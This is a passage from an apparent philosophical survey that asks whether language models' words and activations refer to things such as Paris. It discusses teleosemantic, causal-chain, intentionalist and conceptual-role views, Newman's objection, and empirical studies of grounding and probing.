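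The selection condition is harder to meet, because success in pre-training depends only on the text, not on the facts about France. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning. In their simplified example, judges choose the more accurate of two answers, and an automatic procedure then makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. One answer might say that the French president lives in Paris, and the other that he lives in Lyon. The judges choose Paris because that is where the president lives. If the Paris state helped to produce this answer, the procedure will tend to strengthen its influence. After many such adjustments, the state has its influence partly because it carried accurate information about Paris. If it later contributes to a false answer about the city, it fails to perform the function it was selected for, and so misrepresents Paris.

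They also suggest, more tentatively, that pre-training is sometimes enough. Othello-GPT's activations track the board, for example, presumably because the position determines which moves are legal. They expect this mostly in domains with strict rules. Geography has few such rules, so the case that the Paris state refers to something in the world depends largely on fine-tuning.

Judges may see many answers about Paris, but they will never see one about most French villages. It is unclear how training could have selected a state for carrying information about those villages. A defender could reply that fine-tuning selects the general mechanism a model uses to recall facts, much as evolution selected eyes that can see things no ancestor ever saw. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on whether a model has such a mechanism and whether fine-tuning shapes it.

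### Does a model need its own contact with the world?

Harnad accepts that people learn most words through other words. In *Vector Grounding?* he answers a correspondent's suggestion that models are grounded in other people's experiences, as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. He replies that blind people connect what they are told to things they have perceived and done themselves, as did Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood. A model that has only received text has no experiences of its own to connect that text to.

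This reply exposes a weakness in the uranium example. People who have never seen uranium have still handled metal and felt heat, and they use this experience to make sense of what they read. The example shows that a person can refer to any one thing without direct contact with it, but it doesn't follow that something could refer to everything without direct contact with anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a model's dependence on people concerns how its states got their meaning, not whether they have any. Recanati's groundedness thesis gives them some support, because it requires only that somebody at the end of the chain use the word without borrowing it, and people do this for the words in a model's training text. The thesis also applies to each word separately and allows a borrower to borrow every word. It therefore doesn't rule out that a model's words refer, even though the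 model depends on people for all of them. But the thesis gives only a necessary condition for reference, so meeting it doesn't show that a model has joined the chain.

Harnad may also be asking about something other than reference. He writes that he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means, and he asks what it would take for words to mean something *to* a model. Both sides could then be right, because a model's internal state could be about Paris even if the word "Paris" means nothing to the model.

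Cojocariu (2026) attacks the selection condition more directly in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. He argues that teleosemantics owes its appeal to examples such as frogs. A frog whose visual system responded to shadows instead of flies went hungry, so the frogs that survived were those that could detect flies. The world itself did the selecting. In fine-tuning, a rater compares a piece of text with her own beliefs and gives it a score. The rater is in contact with the world, but only her judgement of the text reaches the model. Cojocariu concludes that the model's only connection to the world is borrowed from the raters.

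The objection is strongest where raters are wrong. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would strengthen the states that lead to "Sydney", just as it would if they were right. We can then ask whether training selected these states for tracking capitals or for tracking what raters think. A similar question arises about frogs, which snap at pellets as well as flies. A common answer is that their detectors are for flies, because flies fed the frogs' ancestors and pellets did not. The same reasoning suggests that a model's states are for earning approval, which a convincing falsehood can also earn.

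Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters usually approve of true answers because they are true, especially when developers ask them to check. That is plausible for questions about the capital of France, but less so for questions that most raters get wrong. In a footnote, they dismiss traditional worries about exactly which content a state has, arguing that a scientific theory of representation needn't settle them. But the worry matters here, because the state could represent either the city or people's opinions of it.

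Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. A frog's detector is coupled to the fly, since it stops firing when the fly goes away. Real fires are among the remote causes of a model's parameters, but no fire burning today changes its states. He imagines settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. "Outside" soon makes them think of a place where they can't breathe, and "storm" of dust. The model keeps recommending a step outside for some fresh air until somebody trains it on what the settlers write. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states follow text about a world rather than the world itself.

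The Mars case shows that a model can be badly out of date, but that isn't a failure of reference. The advice to step outside is dangerous because "outside" refers to what is beyond the airlock. A cousin on Earth who had never heard about conditions on Mars might give the same advice in a letter. Coupling is also too strict a requirement for reference in general, since people can think about Napoleon even though he is dead and their thoughts can't respond to what he does. Cojocariu could say that people who think about Napoleon are coupled to the world in other ways, but then his objection becomes Harnad's.

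Cojocariu also compares models to pictures. A photograph of a cat preserves the layout of the scene and was partly caused by a real cat, yet he thinks nobody would say it refers to the cat. An AI-generated picture may look identical though no cat posed for it, and he thinks models are more like this picture. He adds that a map drawn from other maps preserves the geography although its maker never saw the land. But such a map may still be a map of Paris, and if it is wrong about Paris, a visitor who follows it can get lost. If copying doesn't stop a map from being about Paris, we need a further reason to think it stops a model's states from being about Paris.

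Cojocariu's further reason is that he defines grounding as an achievement of living things that experience the world. By the time a child learns the word "cat", she has seen, touched and perhaps been scratched by cats, and she connects the word to these encounters. A model starts with the word's connections to other words and can't work back from them to such encounters. He infers that no test of what a model says could distinguish real grounding from great skill with language. This may be true of grounding as he defines it, but people who use "grounding" to mean reference needn't accept that it involves experience, and by his own reasoning no conversation with a model could show that it does.

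### Is borrowed reference still reference?

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that people solved the grounding problem and that models avoid having to solve it by using the results. They use a mathematical diagram to show how a question leads to a claim about the world. The human part includes an arrow from people to the world, which stands for experience. The model's part has no such arrow, and a human reader has to take the final step of turning the model's output into a claim about something in the world, such as Paris.

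Floridi and colleagues illustrate the difference between people and models with the example of learning that Paris is the capital of France. A person might study a map, walk past government buildings or take part in political conversations in which "capital" matters. A model adjusts its parameters to fit sentences in which "Paris", "capital" and "France" occur together. A person can also move from the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" to the city itself and ask whether the sentence is true. They think a model can only move from one quoted sentence to another.

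The diagram can't prove this, because its makers relied on the same argument when they left out the model's arrow to the world. They also respond to Coelho Mollo and Millière, allowing that some of a model's states might track features of the world. But they say this tracking would be parasitic on what people had already done, so any reference would be derivative. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the reference comes from people, so the dispute is over whether derivative reference counts as reference. In people it usually does. For example, a schoolchild who has only read about Napoleon can get the date of his death wrong, and the mistake is still about Napoleon.

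Harnad also dislikes the word "circumvent", but for the opposite reason. A later post on his blog, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, describes models as cheating on the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because they have access to almost everything people have written. Turing did not explicitly consider that possibility.

### Do words keep their reference when a model uses them?

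The other approach does not depend on a theory of activations. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins with ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student, Luke, who sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

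Luke's only source is a one-sentence article containing the same mistake. He has never met Peano, and the one substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. The message is false, so something other than his beliefs must make the name refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that it refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

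They also draw on Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but each group's word referred to the liquid on its own planet, because that was the liquid they had been using it for.

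Suppose a model reads the article about Peano and writes the same false sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen reply to the objection that the model has received only strings of letters, which don't determine what they refer to. They say that these strings have a history, which can give them a reference even if the user knows nothing about it. Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either, and he is wrong about the person it leads to. They argue that reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They think a model's ordinary way of conversing is some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved it.

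Membership in a speech community may require some ability to draw inferences. People who can't tell an elm from a beech still know that an elm is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen don't see this as a serious obstacle, since language models are best at learning connections between words. They defend only the claim that a model's words refer, not the claim that the model itself refers to anything by using them.

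A harder objection is that reference may also depend on the speaker's intentions. Saul Kripke, who did much to develop this account of names, thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. If Kripke is right, a word's history isn't enough without that intention.

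Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye think that models can't refer to things in the world. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they describe a woman called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen a flying mammal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, since she meant the animal. Her intention seems to settle what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to choose the other meaning.

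They extend this from ambiguous words to all words. The same sounds could belong to any number of possible languages, and the speaker's intentions help determine which one is in use. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. Intentions have limits, because a speaker in Toronto can't sensibly expect to be understood as talking about a car. But on this view, words that nobody intends in any way have no meaning.

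Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that borrowing a word's reference from another speaker takes an intention to defer to that speaker. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. Her word then means whatever the original speaker meant by it, because she is deferring to that speaker. In their view, models have no intentions of the right kind, so they can't borrow reference in this way.

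The bat example is a weaker objection than it seems. A model's activation for "bat" after a sentence about caves differs from its activation after one about cricket, so something in the model besides the letters distinguishes the two meanings. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the activation could be about the animal and could determine which "bat" the model has written. It would then play part of the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye assign to intentions, whether or not it is an intention.

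It is also unclear how deliberate deference has to be. Small children pick up words from their parents without thinking about whose usage to follow, and we still take their words to have meaning. If a habit of following other people's usage is enough, a model has something like it, because training made it conform to their usage. But a parrot that copies its owner conforms too. The ability to use a word in inferences is a natural candidate for what distinguishes a new member of the community from a copyist.

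Mandelkern and Linzen have therefore refuted the argument that a system whose input is only text can't produce words that refer. But they haven't shown what connects a particular model's use of a word with the word's history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right to demand such a connection, but they haven't shown that only a full-blown intention could provide it. Joo Yull Rhee takes a position between the two in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Rhee thinks a model may have a derivative kind of reference through human language, but that a word's history doesn't explain how the model picks out the right referent in context. A full account would also have to describe the numerical states that do this.

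Either approach gives only weak grounds for saying that the stipulated model refers to Paris. A person supplies the sentence containing the word "Paris", and the model only marks it as true. The person's words refer, but the verdict doesn't show that the model has joined the community that uses them. The selection argument doesn't help much either. If training rewarded the model only for its verdict on this one sentence, a state that recognised the string of letters would have earned the reward as reliably as a state that tracked the city.

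### Names that a model introduces

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) consider what they call bibliotechnism, the idea that a language model is a cultural technology like a printing press or a photocopier, which passes on information without creating new content. One objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can be defended against this objection, because a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from.

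It is harder to explain how new names for new things refer. Suppose a coding agent finds an unfamiliar fault in a program, calls it "Marigold" and later writes that it has repaired Marigold. Nobody had used that name for the fault before, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier use. But it seems to refer to the fault, because the agent's report would be false if the fault were still there.

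Lederman and Mahowald point out that such cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions, because the agent would then have intended "Marigold" to stand for the fault, as a person would have. Interpretationists such as Dennett can readily accept this explanation. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, under interpretationism, even very simple creatures could have such states, and they do not claim that models are conscious or intelligent.

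A bibliotechnist might try to do without intentions by treating "Marigold" as short for a description such as "the fault in the login page", whose words people have already given a meaning. This works if the agent wrote down the description and tied the name to it, but someone or something still had to make the name stand for the description. We could credit that to a user who reads the report and starts using the name, but if only other agents read the report, no person ever uses the name.

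Here the groundedness thesis supports the opposite conclusion, because it requires someone to use "Marigold" without borrowing it, and the agent is the only candidate. A user who asks whether Marigold is fixed is deferring to the agent, much as Recanati's patient defers to her doctor. So the chain of deference can end with people for every word a model learned in training, but not for every word it later uses. Training also can't have selected a state for tracking this fault, because the fault appeared only afterwards. The best hope for Coelho Mollo and Millière's account is their suggestion that a model can acquire temporary functions from its current task.

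### What do images and robots add?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model doesn't need a camera or a body to solve the grounding problem, since text and fine-tuning can be enough. They also argue that adding a camera or a body, which is many people's first idea, isn't sufficient. In an early draft, they imagined a model trained on recorded streams of sensory data. This model would still have no live connection during training to the things in the recordings. If its only task was to predict how a recording continued, its success would depend on the recording, just as success in predicting text depends on the text.

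Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to real systems. CLIP learned to match images with their captions. To match a photograph of the Eiffel Tower with the right caption, it needs states that connect certain patterns of pixels with certain words. They doubt that this gives any of its states the function of tracking the tower. Models such as Flamingo and LLaVA attach an image processor to an existing language model. On their account, such a system can inherit whatever reference the language model already had, but the images don't add to it.

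Robots differ in the same way. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps for a robot. The robot's success or failure does not change the language model's parameters, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. RT-2 and later systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, instructions and movements together. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training these systems selects some states because they help the robot to act successfully. A state that guides a gripper towards a cup fails if there is no cup there, whatever any rater thinks. But if training rewards a robot only for reproducing movements that people recorded, success again depends on a record of what people did.

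Training of this kind answers part of Cojocariu's objection, because feedback from the world can now correct the system without a rater. He would still object that the robot has nothing at stake, and that training on large batches of data is unlike a life in which one encounter follows another. Harnad allows that a robot might ground its words, but only if its abilities came close to a person's.

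Floridi and colleagues are not persuaded that cameras or robots would connect a model's words to the world, since a camera delivers only pixels, which are another representation. They discuss a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which a model predicted a word more easily when given a matching scene, by more than the words' usual co-occurrence would explain. Certain attention heads carried the information from the scene to the word, and predictions got worse when the researchers disabled some of them. Floridi and colleagues reply that the model has only learned to connect one set of representations with another. But this objection seems to apply to people too. A human brain receives only nerve signals from the eyes, and nobody infers that people can't refer to what they see. If there is a relevant difference, it must lie in what the system does with the signals or in how it came to do it.

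A robot's training would help connect the word "cup" to what it refers to long before it did the same for "capital". A robot can try to pick up a cup and find that it was wrong about where the cup was, but it can't physically interact with Paris's status as the capital of France. It would have to learn about that status largely as people do, by being told.

Even a model whose states refer may not divide up the world as people do. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that unusual training could give a model's states unusual contents. A state that looks like the concept of a capital might track something slightly different, such as the city that news reports name to mean a country's government. It would pick out Paris for France but might pick out The Hague for the Netherlands.

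Neither Coelho Mollo and Millière nor their critics think that whatever refers to a thing must also understand it. The externalist argument depends on reference being possible without understanding. Mandelkern and Linzen chose Luke because he knows almost nothing about Peano, and what he does believe is false. If his message can still be about Peano, then we learn very little about what a model understands by showing that its sentence is about Paris.

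## Can relations among words supply meaning on their own?

Luke's message is about Peano only because other people had connected the name with the man long before Luke came across it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that critics such as Bender and Koller overstate the importance of such connections. They hold that a word's meaning lies mainly in how it relates to other words, and that a model could learn those relations from text even if nothing tied its words to the world.

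Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that exist only as online records. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities, so they conclude that the things the word refers to can't determine the concept. Very roughly, the odd stamps share a role: someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and it changes when they do. For example, once credit cards became a form of payment, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

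Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. It resembles Brandom's account of concepts, but it depends only on how a system's internal states relate to one another and doesn't require the system to commit itself to anything. The theory easily accounts for the concept of a perpetual motion machine, which people can reason about although no such machine is possible. It also suits "capital", since knowing what a capital is seems to be largely a matter of knowing how capitals relate to cities, countries and governments. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others.

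They argue that text could teach a model these roles because people's concepts produced the text, just as someone can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Whether a particular model has learned the roles depends on its internal states, and knowing what it was trained on isn't enough to settle that. The theory strongly supports the view that "capital" has meaning for a chatbot that connects the word with thousands of others, but it gives no such support for the stipulated model, whose single verdict gives the word no relations to anything.

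Piantadosi and Hill also make the bolder claim that the right relations among words allow you to determine what a word refers to. A small example shows how far this is true.

### Six places and three relations

Take France, Italy and Spain, together with Paris, Rome and Madrid. Suppose a learner has six labels for these places but doesn't know which label belongs to which place. All it knows is which labels stand in the relation "is the capital of". We can measure what it is missing by counting the ways of exchanging the six places that leave this relation intact. An exchange f does so if

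x is the capital of y exactly when f(x) is the capital of f(y).

A city can't swap places with a country, because the relation runs in only one direction. But the three city-country pairs can swap places freely, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible arrangements, including the original. As far as the learner can tell, the label for Paris could equally refer to Rome, as long as the label for France refers to Italy.

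Adding the relation "borders" reduces the possibilities to two. Of the three countries, only France borders both of the others, so the labels "France" and "Paris" can each go in only one place. The labels "Italy" and "Spain" can still be swapped if the labels for their capitals are swapped too. Adding the order of the countries by population, which is France, Italy, Spain, rules out that swap and leaves one possibility.

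This helps Piantadosi and Hill's case. Three relations were enough for six places, and a large body of text contains far more relations than that, which leaves few exchanges that could preserve them all. One exception concerns truth. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. Imagine a system with two values, a and b, and an operation that gives a when both inputs are a, and gives b otherwise. If a is "true", the operation is "and". If a is "false", the same operation is "or", since "or" gives "false" only when both inputs are false. Adding a symbol for "not" doesn't help, because "not" turns each value into the other on both readings. Burns and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their probes, which could separate two groups of sentences without showing which group was the true one. Determining which value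 is "true" takes something outside the system of relations, such as the fact that people mostly assert what they take to be true.

### Newman's objection

The learner in the example already knew what "is the capital of" and "borders" mean. A model that has only text doesn't start with that knowledge, and would have to learn the meaning of "borders" from text like that of any other word. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed how important it is to know what the relations are. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science tells us only about the structure of the world.

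Any six objects on a desk, say a pen, a mug, a key, a coin, a lamp and a stapler, can stand in for France, Italy, Spain and their capitals. If the key stands for Paris and the pen for France, the pair "key, pen" goes on a list with the pairs for the other two capitals. Similar lists can be made for "borders" and for the order of population. In set theory any list of pairs counts as a relation, however arbitrary, so the objects have exactly the same structure as the places, including the version with only one possible labelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains that any collection of things has a given structure, provided there are enough of them. So if the relations can be anything at all, saying that the world has a certain structure tells us only how many things there are.

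Adding relations made it possible to tell Italy from Spain, but it can't solve this problem, because we can match each new relation with another list. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out that the objection has two readings. On one, the relations are completely unspecified, and knowing the structure amounts to knowing how many things there are. On the other, we know how the relations between things are arranged but not which things they connect, which is still a lot to know. The learner with six labels began in this second position.

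Hilary Putnam later used the same idea to argue that nothing fixes what our words refer to. Suppose "Paris" refers to Rome, "Rome" to Madrid and "Madrid" to Paris, while country names keep their usual reference. Suppose also that "is the capital of" stands for the relation that Rome has to France, Madrid has to Italy and Paris has to Spain. Then "Paris is the capital of France", "Rome is the capital of Italy" and "Madrid is the capital of Spain" are all still true. A system that judges them true is correct on either interpretation, so even perfect truth judgements don't settle which city its word "Paris" refers to.

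In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) finds this conclusion incredible and looks for the mistake. Many philosophers would say that causal chains connect our words to things, and that no suitable chain runs from Rome to our use of "Paris". Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "words refer to what causes people to use them", we can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else. Lewis replies that this misunderstands the proposal, which requires an interpretation to respect the actual causal connections, not just to make our sentence about causes true. So something could connect a model's words to Paris even if the model couldn't state what it was.

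Lewis preferred a different solution, which he took from G. H. Merrill. Some things and classes have natural boundaries, while others are miscellaneous collections. His example of a miscellaneous collection is a single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to such an object, but other things being equal, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that assigns its words the more natural things and relations. The relation between a country and its capital is therefore a better candidate than one that holds between key and pen only because we put that pair on a list.

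But "is the capital of" isn't especially natural either, since it depends on laws and customs. Paris, Rome and Madrid are also the largest cities in their countries, so "is the largest city of" fits all three pairs equally well, and size is arguably more natural than legal status. To tell the two relations apart, we need a country like Australia, where Sydney is larger than Canberra. Naturalness can therefore exclude absurd interpretations, but we need facts to choose between the sensible ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher William Demopoulos objects more generally that theories can contain significant claims about relations that aren't natural, and that people can understand a theory without assuming that its relations are natural.

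A third reply is based on how a system uses its structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, agrees with Newman that structural matches are easy to find. Distances in the activity of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but they would not represent the asteroids, because a closer match doesn't help the frog catch more flies. Williams argues that a structure represents something only if the system's processing responds to the structure and the system's success depends on how well the structure matches that thing. This condition excludes the objects on the desk, because matching them more closely would not improve a model's answers about Europe.

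Each of these replies adds a cause, a fact about nature or a use to the relations among words. Piantadosi and Hill can accept that "Paris" needs such an addition and still say that a model's concept of a capital gets most of its meaning from its role. But they would then have to give up the claim that the right relations are enough to determine reference.

### Does text carry the structure of the world?

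Williams's reply leaves text itself as the one serious competitor. If sentences about places have much the same structure as the places, a model's activations might match the map of Europe only because they match what people write about Europe. So it matters what researchers found when they compared the activations of text-trained models with the world.

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave three early language models, including BERT, prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the resulting activations with a standard coordinate system that places similar colours close together. Williams reports that the two arrangements matched modestly, but more closely than chance would explain. The models had never received an image, so text evidently contains some information about which colours look alike. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*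 (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes more recent research showing that language models can reproduce people's associations between colours and adjectives.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect such a structure to a simple world, such as a grid with directions. According to Piantadosi and Hill, large models needed only a few examples to align their words with the real arrangement. The counting method explains why a few examples can be enough. Suppose a learner knows only the clockwise order of the four compass directions and that they are a quarter turn apart. It could rotate all four labels together, so there are four possible labellings. Showing it which way is north leaves only one. In the example of the three countries, pointing at Rome narrows the possible labellings as much as the order of population does. Relations among words can't provide a first example,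 but they greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

Geography provided more detailed evidence. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes that could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of text-predicting models such as Llama 2. However, the researchers trained the probes on the real coordinates, so they supplied the information about which direction in the activations was north.

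Chen and colleagues then tested whether models use these directions. In two models from before the chatbot era, they pushed the activation for a city towards or away from the value that the probe associated with its true coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at completing sentences about which country the city was in, and pushing it closer made them slightly better. Williams finds this suggestive but incomplete. The models had learned only to predict text, so Williams thinks they should have been judged on whether their answers were probable, but the researchers measured whether the answers were true. The researchers also did not compare the map with the alternative, the pattern of which names occur together in text.

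Williams describes an experiment to test whether a model relies on a structure that matches the world or only on one that matches writing about it. The experiment uses cases where the two probably differ. For example, writers probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers would adjust a model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word patterns, and see which change improved its answers more. If fitting the real capitals improved the answers more, we would have reason to say that the model relies on a structure that matches the world.

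Later work has added to the evidence of a match but has not made this comparison. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined how models group different mentions of the same thing. The models' groupings fitted the real ones better than those of FastText, an older way of deriving word vectors from text, and different language models had similar structures. A learner that can tell when two mentions concern the same city has one of the relations it needs, but this relation is also among the easiest to match with a list.

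### What can a model know without senses?

In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Ellie Pavlick proposed testing part of this dispute by looking for measurable differences between the concepts of text-only models and those of systems with other kinds of input. If there are none, there is little reason to think that grounding in the senses matters here. If there are some, data from people can show which system's concepts are closer to human ones.

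Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that thousands of people had already used to rate them. Seven of the scales, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it calls up a mental image, didn't mention particular senses or movements. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concerned movements of body parts, such as the hands or torso.

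People also disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether each model resembled individual people less than those people resembled one another. The table shows, for each model, the number of scales on which they found no evidence that it did. Ciaccio and Rinaldi note which models had learned from images as well as text.

| Model | Learned from images | Non-sensorimotor scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
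|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Altogether, the models succeeded in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first group of scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. The two text-only models failed all 22 of their comparisons on the senses and movement. Images seem to help, particularly with ratings of how concrete a word is and how easily people can picture it. But they can't fully explain GPT-4's success, since Gemini had images too and did no better than the text-only models on the senses and movement.

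The instructions asked the models what human beings think, so a low score means that a model was bad at predicting people's reports about their experience. A model could have or lack this knowledge whether or not it has experiences of its own. Text may be able to supply the missing knowledge. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, one study substantially improved models' sensorimotor ratings by fine-tuning them on a sample of people's ratings, which are only words and numbers.

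Like text-trained models, people who were born blind learn about colour mainly from what others say. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people born with little or no sight understood and responded to colour words much as sighted people do. So a person can acquire a rich concept of something visible without seeing it, and nobody doubts that a blind person who says that violet resembles blue is talking about violet. The findings on colour are similar for blind people and text-trained models.

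The comparison between blind people and text-only models is limited because blind people have other experiences to draw on, as Harnad said of Helen Keller. Xu and colleagues point out that knowledge from touch and internal sensations overlaps with visual knowledge. A text-only model has none of these sources, and it does worst on movement, which blind people have plenty of experience with. Xu and colleagues add that studies of blind people have often used only a narrow range of words, such as names of colours or objects.

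The models in Xu and colleagues' study are now several generations old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in two ways that gave very different results. In one, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and movement. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between two groups of people's ratings would be about 0.89. Larger models did better, so this gap may well continue to shrink.

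The other method was to name an abstract concept, such as justice, and ask what came to mind. No model's answers had a correlation above 0.37 with people's, while the correlation between groups of people was above 0.9. Larger models were not reliably better. The models listed too many words that are merely associated with the concept and too few feelings and states of mind. Their answers were also much more similar to one another's than to people's.

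This is awkward for anyone who expected text to be enough to supply the meaning of at least abstract words, such as "capital". But I wouldn't make too much of it, because the figure for people compares averages over whole groups, and a single person would agree with the average less closely. What comes to mind first is also a poor guide to what someone means. A judge who thinks of courts when she hears "justice" and a prisoner who thinks of anger can still disagree about whether a sentence was just, which they could hardly do if they had different concepts. Chlapanis and colleagues looked inside some of the models and found features connected with the senses and social life. Strengthening these features made the models mention such things more often, so the models apparently had the information but didn't produce it unprompted as people do.

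### Do matching words and pictures settle what the words are about?

Suppose one network is trained only on text and another only on images. If both arrange their vectors for dogs, cats and lorries in the same pattern, we might be able to match words to pictures without ever seeing the two together. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) collect evidence in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that this is often possible. They hypothesise that systems trained separately on text, images, sound or recordings of brain activity share an underlying geometry.

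Schnaus and colleagues matched a language model with a vision model using only the distances between vectors within each. With ten kinds of object, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair words with pictures, few enough for a computer to check them all. In a small trial, the best match was sometimes completely correct. A classifier built on this method put 51.1% of images into the right one of ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing. In another study, a simulated learner started with some known pairs of words and images, then had to match two new words with two new images. It matched them correctly about 80% of the time with about 21 known pairs, and about 90% of the time with 83.

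Other matches are much weaker. In one comparison of word vectors with brain activity in people listening to stories, the average correlation was below 0.1. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the methods for producing vectors may themselves make different kinds of data look alike, much as a ZIP file gives documents and photographs the same format. Their explanation for the shared geometry is that people come across trails and mountains together, so they write about them together and photograph them together. They reject the more ambitious suggestion that this geometry reveals the fundamental structure of reality.

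The matching studies largely answer the relabelling problem. If swapping "dog" and "cat" left the pattern unchanged, no method could use the pattern alone to pair each word with the right pictures. The success of such methods suggests that many such swaps do change the pattern. The match also isn't trivial in Newman's sense, because the researchers measured distances on both sides rather than inventing a relation to fit.

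But they only matched one set of vectors with another. Newman could still use a list of pairs, as before, to map the shared pattern onto objects on a desk. We rule this out because we know that light from a dog, not from the stapler, produced the photograph. Ramidi and Scharp also rely on this kind of causal knowledge, since they say that the patterns must have been "caused in the right way". Their answer to Newman is therefore a version of the causal reply, which the geometry alone couldn't have provided.

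The geometry does reduce how much causal contact a model needs to learn what words refer to. Ramidi and Scharp imagine giving Bender and Koller's octopus a camera. It could arrange its own pictures by similarity, then try different ways of matching them to the islanders' words until the two patterns fitted. It might then learn what "coconut" refers to, and even produce a picture of one, without having seen a coconut. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* similarly describes relations among words as the medium through which a model could come to refer to things, not as a substitute for reference.

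Ramidi and Scharp's own example of dragons shows why matching patterns of similarity can't substitute for reference. The English word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster", its Portuguese counterpart is close to the Portuguese words for those things, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters. The patterns match, as they might for "Paris", but there are no dragons for the word to refer to.

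## How does a model work out what the capital of France is?

If the meaning of "capital" lies mainly in how a system uses the word, we need to know what a model does with it. Researchers have studied this most closely with prompts such as "The capital of France is", which have one short correct answer. A model could reach "Paris" by storing the words "capital", "France" and "Paris" together, by applying a general operation for finding a country's capital, or by drawing on a structured model of countries and their governments. The answer is the same in each case, so we can tell them apart only by examining the computation.

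### From "France" to "Paris"

Much of the early evidence came from causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model stores a fact. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the method's three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The capital of France is", and researchers record the probability it gives to "Paris". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "France", and the probability drops. In the last run, they add the noise again but restore a single activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that activation carried information the model needed.

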